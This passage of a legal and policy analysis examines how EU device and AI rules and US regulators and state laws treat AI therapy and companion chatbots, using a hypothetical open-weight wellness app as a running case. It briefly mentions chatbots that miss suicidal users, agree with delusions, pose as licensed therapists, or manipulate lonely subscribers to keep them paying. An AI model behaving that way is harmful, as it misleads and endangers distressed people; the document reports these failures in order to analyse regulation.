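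The manufacturer of a therapy chatbot would have a weak argument for class I. It could claim that the product delivers therapy and doesn't inform anyone's decision, but users decide whether to see a doctor partly based on what the chatbot tells them. Since a suicidal user could die after a falsely reassuring reply, a notified body could reasonably insist on a class above IIa. Another rule puts therapeutic devices in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines the patient's treatment. That rule might cover a chatbot that assessed someone's depression and adjusted the therapy by itself.

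For a class IIa app, the notified body audits how the manufacturer designs, tests and changes its product and handles complaints. It also reviews technical documents, including the risk analysis, the software tests and the clinical evidence that the app's benefits outweigh its risks. It normally checks the manufacturer's evidence rather than running its own trial. After granting a certificate, it returns at least once a year and makes at least one unannounced visit every five years. The manufacturer is responsible for the whole device, including any model it downloaded.

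No generative AI therapy chatbot appears to have an EU certificate. The closest product may be Prof. Valmed, which has a class IIb certificate. According to Heise's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, it uses a language model to search validated medical sources and gives health professionals answers with references. A notified body has therefore certified a product built on a language model, but its users are clinicians, who can check the references.

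Another chatbot, Limbic Access, got a class IIa certificate in January 2023, according to Health Tech World's *Mental health chatbot gains medical device status in world first* (2023). Its maker also makes the phone therapy agent in the FDA's pilot. But the certificate is British and doesn't allow sales in the EU. Limbic Access also assesses people who refer themselves for therapy but doesn't treat them.

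### The proposed revision

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Medical Device Regulation, including a new Rule 11. The regulatory affairs organization RAPS reported a Commission official as saying that the aim was to avoid putting software in a higher class when it has little effect on patients. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, a position paper from the industry association COCIR, objects that key terms such as "inform" and "drive" are too open to interpretation. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* considers the changes modest and expects almost all medical software to remain in class IIa or higher. If so, a therapy chatbot would still need assessment by a notified body.

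The proposal could have a larger effect on the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing says it would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to it. The Council's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), dated June 5, was only a progress report, and the existing Rule 11 applies until both institutions adopt a new one.

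### High-risk AI systems

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems and much lighter ones on everyone else. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that an AI product is high-risk if one of the product laws listed in the Act covers it and requires an outside body to assess it. The Medical Device Regulation is on the list, so a therapy chatbot in class IIa or above is high-risk, while a class I device is not.

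The draft guidelines say that consumer products can be high-risk and that harm to health includes psychological trauma. But they also say that this part of the Act doesn't extend the product laws to products they don't already cover, so a wellness chatbot can't become high-risk by this route, however dangerous it is. Its crisis detector fits the Act's description of a "safety component" well, since it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, but it can't become high-risk this way either because it isn't part of a regulated product.

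A system can also be high-risk because it is put to one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage or recognizing emotions from biometric data. Fernlight only reads text, so it probably falls outside the list, but it would be high-risk if the founders added a feature that guessed a subscriber's mood from her voice. A vague description can also make a system high-risk. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the draft guidelines treat a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses unless its provider excludes them.

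The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documents and logs, make human oversight possible, and test accuracy and security. It must also show that the training, validation and test data met quality standards. That is difficult for an app maker that downloaded Qwen3, because Alibaba hasn't published the training data.

These duties don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from August 2, 2028 to regulated products such as medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which duties it will limit because a product law already provides equivalent protection.

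Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, which favors self-hosting. A company that started selling a certified therapy chatbot in 2027 could keep the same downloaded weights for years and never come under those rules. A company using an API might lose the exemption when its provider retired the model and the company had to switch to another. The Medical Device Regulation would apply to both companies throughout, but the AI Act would give the self-hosting company a reason not to replace an outdated model.

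### Rules that reach wellness apps

The Act's bans apply to wellness apps too. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that distort behavior by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. Regulators don't have to prove that a company meant to cause harm.

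An app could break either rule if it tried to keep lonely subscribers paying by telling them their friends didn't care about them. The bans are less useful against most of the failures researchers have documented. A chatbot that misses a crisis isn't manipulating anyone, and one that agrees with a delusion may just be poorly trained. Severe depression can count as a disability, but ordinary grief or loneliness may not count as a vulnerability. Regulators would also have to link the app to significant harm, which is hard when users were already distressed.

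The bans cover AI systems, so they apply to Fernlight's app but not to Alibaba's model. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. If Fernlight had an annual turnover of €300,000, its maximum fine would be €21,000, which would hurt the founders less than an order to withdraw the app.

The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and this ban takes more account of how much control a company has. Among other things, it prohibits selling a system without adequate safeguards if the system foreseeably produces such material. The European Parliament and Council suggest that companies "retaining effective control" of a system, for instance through a web interface, could track and report misuse. When someone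 gets around the safeguards, the correction reasonably expected of a company depends partly on whether it released the system as open source. Legislators could use the same approach for suicidal users, but so far they haven't.

Since August 2, 2026, the provider of a chatbot has also had to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule applies whether or not the system is high-risk, as the law firm Pearl Cohen notes. Under the Commission's final guidelines, the test is what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, with special consideration for children and vulnerable people, according to the privacy company TrustArc. Fernlight shouldn't rely on the exception, because many of its subscribers are distressed. The rule doesn't require Fernlight to name its model or to say that no clinician is reading the conversation.

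Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. Systems that were on sale before August 2026 had until December 2 to comply. Mayer Brown mentions a possible exemption for content that people consume immediately, if marking isn't technically feasible and they know it comes from AI. An app that stores its conversations would have a weaker claim to this exemption. An API provider might add the marks for its customers, but Fernlight would have to add them itself.

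### Duties on the model developer

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules, though only the EU's highest court can interpret them authoritatively. A model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). All but the smallest Qwen3 models are far above that threshold.

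The model's provider is whoever develops it and first offers it in the EU under its own name, even if the model is free and the developer is outside the EU. If a developer uploads its weights to a site like Hugging Face, the developer, not the site, is the provider. A developer can avoid this role by clearly ruling out use of its model in the EU. An app maker that still put the model into a product for people in the EU would become the model's provider.

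EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could significantly affect the EU market. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing this risk. The table lists the duties of the app maker and the model developer.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
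| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Give documentation to app makers | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

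Nothing in the first five rows requires a developer to check how its model responds to a suicidal user. A developer could meet even the requirement in the last row, which concerns very large-scale risks, without testing the model as a therapist.

The incident duty does affect individual users, though. The European Commission considers an incident serious if the model "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several outcomes, including death and serious harm to someone's health. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same duty, but they would rarely learn of such a case.

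### How a developer loses the exemption

Article 53(2) of the Act grants the open-source exemption because publishing a model's weights and design already makes it more transparent. This reveals little about the training data, so the developer must still meet the two duties on copyright and training content. The developer must also publish information on the model's design and use, including its capabilities and limitations. Fernlight's founders can read this information, but the provider of their twin's model must prepare documentation specifically for companies that build on it.

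The license must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free. The European Commission says a license fails this test if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, or requires large companies to get a separate license. Llama 3.1's license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate license, so Meta probably doesn't qualify. The Apache and MIT licenses on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 contain no such terms.

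A developer can restrict dangerous uses without losing the exemption, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. Alibaba could therefore probably forbid the use of Qwen3 for unsupervised treatment of severe depression. It currently has little reason to, since the exemption doesn't require such a rule and Alibaba couldn't easily enforce one.

A developer loses the exemption if it charges for access to the model or offers the model only on a site where users pay or see paid advertising. Developers can sell optional services alongside a free download, so Alibaba's paid API shouldn't disqualify it.

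Finally, a developer loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's guidelines estimate the training compute of many language models by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and then by six. Qwen3's 32-billion-weight model trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly two-thirds of the threshold. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which is well above the threshold.

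Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 and has until August 2, 2027 to comply fully. That deadline applies to providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of newer models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a recall, but a recall won't remove the copies on other companies' servers.

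### Article 25 and written agreements

Article 25 can make someone the provider of a high-risk system they didn't build if they put their name on it, substantially modify it, or give it a new high-risk purpose. If a clinic offered Fernlight to its patients as a treatment for anxiety, the clinic would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. Fernlight's founders would then have to give the clinic documents and technical access and tell it about known weaknesses, unless they had clearly specified that nobody may turn their app into a high-risk system. The statement "Fernlight is not therapy" might not be clear enough.

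If the founders sell the treatment themselves, a different paragraph applies. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The paragraph exempts suppliers that release tools or components "other than general-purpose AI models" under a free and open-source license. Qwen3 is a general-purpose model, so Alibaba apparently can't use the exemption.

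On paper, Alibaba and Fernlight would need a written agreement from August 2028. The requirement fits badly with the open-source exemption, which frees Alibaba from preparing documentation for app makers. It is also impractical, because anyone can download Qwen3 without contacting Alibaba. The Apache license is a kind of written agreement, but it doesn't oblige Alibaba to provide any help.

The European Parliament and Council worsened this problem by adding fines for breaking these parts of Article 25. Both sides have a duty to make the agreement, so a regulator could fine Fernlight for not having one. The Commission could solve the problem by accepting a standard document that a developer publishes with its weights. Otherwise, makers of therapy apps would have a strong reason to use an API, which already comes with a contract to which the parties could add the missing terms.

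### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission expects this to happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

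Fernlight is far from this. If the founders fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 with three passes over 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, they would have trained it on 15 million tokens in total.

| | Training tokens | Compute (6 × weights × tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 model | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 12 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Fernlight's fine-tuning | 15 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |

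The founders would have to train on 800,000 times as much text to reach the threshold. If they couldn't estimate the original compute, they would use a lower threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, and would still fall short by a factor of more than 11,000. Even a company with Slingshot's collection of clinical transcripts is very unlikely to have 12 trillion tokens of text from them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

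Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for mental health. Ibrahim and colleagues used very little compute to train models to be warmer, yet the training made them less accurate. The Commission's compute test is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a small modification had changed a model significantly. But this would achieve little, because a modifier's duties cover only the documents, copyright policy and data summary for its own changes. Fernlight would not have to test whether its warmer model agreed with delusions.

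The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that if a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider seems to remain responsible for the modified model's compliance, even though it had no part in the changes. Orrick suggests an exception if the modifier offers the model under its own name. This exception could apply to Compumacy, which publishes its own version of Qwen3. It is less clear whether it applies to Fernlight, which sells an app under its own name but doesn't distribute the model.

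API customers may be treated differently. The Commission says that control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. If Fernlight's API-based counterpart fine-tuned its model to be warmer through OpenAI's service, OpenAI would keep the weights and might count as the modifier.

### Fernlight under both laws

The founders can sell Fernlight in the EU as "stress support" without permission. If they advertise it as a treatment for anxiety disorders, they need a certificate before they can sell it. The table shows the duties each party would have.

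| Party | Fernlight as stress support | Fernlight as a treatment for anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Fernlight's founders | Tell users that they are talking to AI; mark generated text unless exempt; avoid banned manipulation; help staff learn about AI | The same, plus a notified body's certificate, clinical evidence, a representative in the EU, and reports of serious incidents; high-risk duties from August 2028, unless the app was already on sale and hasn't changed significantly |
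| Alibaba, for Qwen3 | Copyright policy and training summary by August 2027 | The same, plus apparently a written agreement with Fernlight from August 2028 |
| API provider, for the twin's model | Copyright policy, training summary, and documents for regulators and customers; more if the model poses systemic risk | The same, plus a written agreement with the twin's founders from August 2028 |
| A clinic that gives the app to patients | Few duties, unless it presents the app as treatment | Follow the instructions, monitor the app and assign trained people to oversee it, once the high-risk duties apply |

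Changing one sentence of advertising greatly changes the founders' duties but barely changes the model developer's. As in the US, the founders would almost certainly choose the wellness version. Neither law would then require them to collect clinical evidence, replace their keyword list with a better crisis detector, or report a subscriber's suicide to a regulator.

If a subscriber in Germany thought Fernlight had broken the AI Act, she could complain to a national authority. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some apps, mainly those from the same company or group as the model inside them. It would therefore normally handle a complaint about ChatGPT, while German officials would handle one about Fernlight. Neither the AI Act nor a device certificate would entitle her to compensation, so she would have to seek it under national law or the EU's new Product Liability Directive.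 Whichever way the founders advertised the app, they would also have to follow EU privacy law, which Italy's data protection authority has used against Replika.

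## What have regulators and US states done about apps sold as wellness or companionship?

Regulators have penalized the makers of mental health and companion apps mainly for mishandling personal data. They have paid less attention to what chatbots tell people in distress, although several state attorneys general are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations. In the main cases, regulators acted against the company whose app people used, not a separate company that had only trained the model. Some US states have passed laws that ban or restrict AI therapy, and a few regulate companion chatbots. Most of these laws would not cover a developer that only publishes weights.

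### Replika and data protection

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. The authority found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, had explained that use poorly, and had not checked users' ages. None of these findings concerned whether Replika's replies had harmed anyone.

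The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika. If the sample conversations Fernlight's founders used for fine-tuning came from real people, the founders would need a legal basis for using them. They would also usually need explicit consent to store what European subscribers write about depression, because EU law gives health data extra protection. Running the model themselves doesn't reduce these duties.

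### Broken privacy promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against almost any company that deceives people or treats them unfairly. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. Neither test depends on whether a product is a medical device, so the FTC can act against apps that the FDA leaves alone.

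HIPAA, the best-known US health privacy law, probably wouldn't protect Fernlight's subscribers, because it covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. But if the founders promise to keep conversations private, the FTC can hold them to that promise. An FTC rule also requires many health apps to notify users after disclosing their data without permission.

In 2023 the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, which connects people with human therapists online, had promised people that their health information would stay private and then shared data about them with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

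A year later, the FTC accused the telehealth company Cerebral of disclosing the data of nearly 3.2 million people to outside companies and of making it hard to cancel subscriptions. Cerebral agreed to about $5.1 million in refunds and a $10 million penalty, but the FTC required only $2 million of the penalty because the company couldn't afford the rest. Fernlight's founders could afford far less. Cerebral and the company in the earlier case both settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

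Neither case involved a chatbot, but the same reasoning would apply to one. If the makers of Fernlight's API twin told subscribers that no other company could read their messages, this would be false, because the API provider receives every conversation. Fernlight's makers could promise this more safely.

The FTC also acts against untested claims about AI. It alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000 to settle. An app maker that compared its chatbot to a therapist without good evidence would face a similar risk. Fernlight makes no such comparison, so the FTC would have to argue that its weak crisis detection was unfair. That argument seems reasonable because subscribers can't inspect a keyword list before they need it, but unfairness is harder to prove than a broken promise.

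### WHOOP and the wellness label

The FDA occasionally challenges companies that describe their products as wellness products. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP maintained that the feature was for wellness, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high blood pressure, so the feature was an unauthorized medical device. A warning letter states the agency's position and demands a response, but it is not a court ruling and imposes no fine. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy to accept some blood pressure estimates as wellness features.

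This reasoning would be hard to apply to Fernlight, because a conversation about stress usually lacks the medical meaning that a blood pressure reading has whatever the company says about it.

### Chatbots that pose as therapists

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and state officials to investigate Character.AI and Meta over chatbots that presented themselves as therapists. The groups argued that the companies were enabling the unlicensed practice of medicine. In August the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into whether both companies had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

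The following month, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they limit harm to children. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to respond. The agency used its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so receiving an order did not imply that a company had broken the law.

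All seven companies that received the FTC's orders offer chatbots directly to the public. Meta also publishes the weights of its Llama models, but the FTC asked about companion products. According to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, the orders define these as programs that people reach through websites, apps or devices. A file of weights does not fit that description. Chai Research, whose app ran on a downloaded model, did not receive an order.

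The FTC has tried to hold the supplier of an AI tool responsible for what its customers might do. In 2024 it charged Rytr, a writing service, with giving people the means to deceive others, because its tool could produce large numbers of fake customer reviews. Rytr settled, but in December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, canceled the settlement order. Rytr also sold a finished service with a feature made for writing reviews, so it was much more closely connected to the possible deception than Alibaba is to Fernlight. The current FTC therefore seems unlikely to pursue a developer just for publishing a general-purpose model.

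### State laws on AI therapy

States license therapists and can punish people who practice without a license, and several have now extended this approach to software. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars a company both from claiming that its AI can provide professional mental health care and from offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide such care.

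Tennessee prohibits anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising it as a qualified mental health professional, according to LexBlog (2026). The law bans only that claim, so a company could still offer a chatbot that behaves like a therapist, provided that it never described the chatbot as one.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) resembles the Illinois law but applies only to corporations and other entities. Maine's law applies to any person, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Utah permits therapy chatbots and regulates them under its Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025). The table compares these six laws with the companion chatbot laws of New York and California.

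| State | Whom the law binds | Main rule | Who can enforce it, and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Any individual, corporation or entity | Don't offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | State licensing department; up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Anyone who operates or provides an AI system | Don't claim that AI can provide professional care, or offer AI programmed to provide it | State health officials; up to $15,000 per violation |
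| Tennessee | Anyone who develops or deploys an AI system | Don't advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | Private parties can sue |
| Vermont | Corporations and entities | Don't offer mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them | Attorney general and private parties, under consumer protection law |
| Maine | Any person | Don't offer therapy unless a licensed professional provides it | Attorney general and consumers, under consumer protection law |
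| Utah | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; protect users' data; limit advertising | State consumer protection division; up to $2,500 per violation |
| New York | Operators of AI companions | Try to detect suicidal statements and refer users to crisis services; remind users that it is AI | Attorney general; up to $15,000 per day |
| California | Operators of companion chatbots | Have a protocol for suicidal users; protect minors | Injured users; $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if higher |

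Consumers in Maine may have difficulty using their right to sue. Verrill (2025) notes that consumers must show financial harm under an earlier chatbot law, which the state enforces in the same way. Someone whose condition worsened after using a free app might have no financial loss to show.

Colorado and Rhode Island also passed laws restricting AI in therapy in 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports that Colorado's law prohibits AI therapy chatbots and has applied since August 12. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) took effect on June 22. According to Orrick's *Rhode Island*, it bars licensed professionals from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own.

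### Stricter rules for supervised chatbots

Some of these laws treat a supervised chatbot more harshly than an unsupervised one. In Illinois, a licensed professional may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". A clinic that copied Therabot, in which clinicians read every message and a second model looked for signs of crisis, would probably break both rules. A company with no clinicians could offer Fernlight's "stress support" and argue that it wasn't therapy.

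Nevada bars its public schools from using AI to perform a counselor's mental health duties, which may have created the same problem in schools. Depending on how much of a counselor's work they do, the ban could cover Alongside and Sonar, the school apps that did well in Common Sense Media's tests, while students could still download much worse apps at home.

Vermont and Maine left more room for careful development. Both exempt approved research, so a trial like Therabot's could go ahead. The Vermont General Assembly also allows FDA-authorized products if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends them. Maine exempts AI that the federal health department or its Medicare agency has authorized, according to Orrick's *Maine*. Limbic might try to rely on this exemption for its therapy agent because the FDA chose it for a Medicare-linked pilot, but that may not count as authorization.

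### Why the counts differ

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Other counts use different dates and definitions of a ban. The April map in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) showed five states, including Utah and Idaho, which are not on Ruder's list. It came out before Colorado, Vermont and Rhode Island passed their laws. In July, Quartz (2026) counted four states with a designated chatbot law and described Utah's approach as disclosure instead of a ban.

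Tennessee may not belong among the seven states, because its law restricts only what companies claim. Hooper Lundy reports that Nebraska also forbids a chatbot to present itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, yet Ruder does not count it. Neither state bans the service itself, so a count of such bans should exclude both. If the count includes laws against chatbots posing as therapists, it should add Nebraska and California. *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* reports that California has extended its ban on impersonating health professionals to AI.

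### Companion chatbots

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both apply even to apps that don't claim to help with mental health, which avoids some of the arguments about what counts as therapy. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking about the user's feelings. California's covers chatbots that can meet someone's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Fernlight remembers its subscribers and speaks to them warmly, so California's law probably covers it even if the founders never meant it to be a companion.

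In New York, an operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service. In California, an operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicidal content, and must publish details of it. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

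The New York and California laws come closest to dealing with the missed crises that researchers have documented, but neither sets a minimum detection rate. Fernlight's founders could argue that their keyword list and crisis line number count as a protocol. New York's attorney general could reply that a list that misses most indirect statements is not a reasonable effort, especially when better classifiers are free. California lets injured users sue the company themselves.

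Rhode Island's companion law will be the next to take effect, on January 1, 2027, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

### Fernlight in Illinois and Utah

Illinois law defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health". "Stress support" arguably aims to improve mental health, so Fernlight could fall within the definition. But the law exempts self-help materials and educational resources that don't claim to offer therapy, and Fernlight's terms of service say it isn't therapy.

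The founders would have a good argument that Fernlight is self-help material, but the state could reject it because a book gives every reader the same advice, while Fernlight responds to one person's distress. Morgan, an Illinois lawmaker, told Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) that the state was acting against bots "pretending to be a therapist", which Fernlight doesn't do in its advertising. The makers of another app, Earkick, called the law "very muddy" and had not limited access in Illinois, according to Newsday. Fernlight's founders would probably keep their app available there too. If they described it as treatment for anxiety, they would clearly break the law.

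Utah's definition depends less on what the founders say. It covers a generative chatbot that holds therapist-like conversations if "a reasonable person would believe" that it can help someone manage or treat a mental health condition. Ordinary stress may not count as such a condition, but a reasonable person who saw Fernlight respond to someone describing depression might think it could help with that. The disclaimer would help the founders' case but would not be conclusive.

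If Utah's law applies, Fernlight can stay on sale there. The app must tell users that it is AI before they first use it, when they return after more than seven days away, and whenever they ask. The founders may not sell users' messages or use them to choose advertisements. Utah's law covers more apps than the Illinois law but requires little of them, and its mandatory rules don't include detecting a crisis.

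Utah's privacy rules are also easier to follow for a company that runs its own model. A supplier may not share users' messages with a third party, but an API customer sends every message to its model provider. The law makes an exception for health information that a contractor needs to make the chatbot work, if both companies follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules. Fernlight's API twin would therefore need a suitable contract with its provider. Fernlight might need one with its cloud host, because the host stores the data.

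The exception also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers health information but doesn't mention other messages, so an API customer could read it as allowing the app to send a provider a comment about depression but not one about football. A court would probably avoid an interpretation that protects other messages more than health information.

### Utah's defense for companies with a safety policy

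Utah offers chatbot suppliers some protection if they do more than the law requires. If the state accuses a therapy chatbot's supplier of practicing without a license or of unprofessional conduct, the supplier has an affirmative defense, meaning it can avoid liability by proving that it wrote a safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. Filing is voluntary, and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing explains the process on its *Mental Health Chatbot* page.

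The policy must describe fifteen procedures. Licensed therapists must help develop and review the chatbot. The supplier must test it before release and regularly afterward, to ensure that its replies pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. The supplier must also have ways to respond immediately to an acute risk of physical harm, let users report harmful conversations, and put users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. It must keep records of the foundation models and training data it used.

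Fernlight's founders could not honestly meet these conditions. They have no therapist, and their keyword list is a poor way to respond to an emergency. Even a well-funded company would struggle with the comparison to human therapy, which the Therabot trial did not make, and with the training records. App makers seldom know all the data behind the original model, so Utah would have to accept a record of what the supplier knew.

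The defense is also narrow, applying only to claims under two subsections of Utah's licensing law. It doesn't protect a company from a negligence suit or from fines for breaking the chatbot law's own privacy and disclosure rules. A company that already has clinicians and a testing program might file a policy for reassurance, but a company like Fernlight would have to spend far more to meet the conditions than it could expect to pay in fines.

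Still, the list of procedures is the most useful part of the law. It requires testing of the finished chatbot and makes the app maker record which model it used. To prevent harm, a state could make these procedures compulsory for any app that invites people to talk about their distress, perhaps with simpler tests for small companies.

### Can these laws reach someone who only publishes weights?

Most of the definitions exclude a developer like Alibaba. In New York and California, an operator is someone who provides a companion or a chatbot platform to users, and Alibaba doesn't do that by publishing Qwen3's weights. The Illinois and Vermont laws cover those who provide, advertise or offer therapy, and a general-purpose model is not therapy.

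Utah law is less clear. It defines a supplier as someone who regularly takes part in consumer transactions, "whether or not the person deals directly with the consumer", according to the text on Justia. A lawyer could argue that this includes companies further up the supply chain. But a developer that gives a model to businesses may not take part in consumer transactions, and model weights can't hold a conversation until someone runs them.

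Nevada's and Tennessee's laws have the broadest wording. Nevada's applies to anyone who "operates or provides" an AI system, whether or not they charge for it, and Tennessee's applies to anyone who develops one. Alibaba may fit both descriptions, but it probably hasn't broken either law, because it did not program Qwen3 specifically for therapy or advertise it as a therapist.

The Hugging Face user ouchni, who uploaded *Psychologist AI*, is in a weaker position. Nevada forbids providers from calling an AI system a therapist, a psychiatrist or "any other term commonly used" for a mental health professional. The model's name seems to do that, and anyone in Nevada can download it. The uploader could argue that weights are only one component of a system. The state would also have to identify the uploader, who might live abroad. Vermont's law would not apply to a private individual.

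An API provider fits Nevada's definition more easily than Alibaba does, because it operates the model that answers the app's users. If an app's system prompt told the model to introduce itself as a licensed counselor, Nevada could argue that the provider knew about the false claim and kept generating it. The argument might fail, because the law forbids "knowingly" causing or programming a system to make such claims, and a provider may never read its customers' prompts. But the state could at least order the provider to check those prompts, while the same order to Alibaba would not be useful.

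### Could federal law override the states?

In 2025 the House of Representatives tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, as Marketplace reported. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told officials to draft legislation overriding many of those laws, but not the ones protecting children. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and six months later Colorado, Vermont and Rhode Island still passed their therapy laws. Congress does not appear to have passed a general ban on state AI laws since then.

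If a federal law overrode state rules, the rules for minors would probably have a better chance of surviving than the bans on AI therapy for adults. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace that she would prefer federal rules because they would be more uniform. App makers would also find one good national standard easier to follow than a different definition of therapy in every state. But a federal law that canceled the state rules without replacing them would leave wellness apps subject to little beyond the FTC's general powers.

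Federal medical device law could also conflict with some state bans. States may not set requirements for a medical device that differ from the FDA's requirements for it. If the FDA eventually authorized a therapy chatbot, its manufacturer could argue that Illinois cannot ban it, though courts have not decided whether this argument would work for AI therapy. Fernlight avoids federal review because it is labeled a wellness app. The FDA has set no requirements for those apps, so Fernlight couldn't use this argument against state law.

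The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not licensed professionals. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. State legislators also plan more bills. In Virginia, a lawmaker named Maldonado proposed a therapy law modeled on the Illinois one, but Virginia was not among the seven states on Ruder's list in November 2026.

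## Whom can a harmed user sue in the United States?

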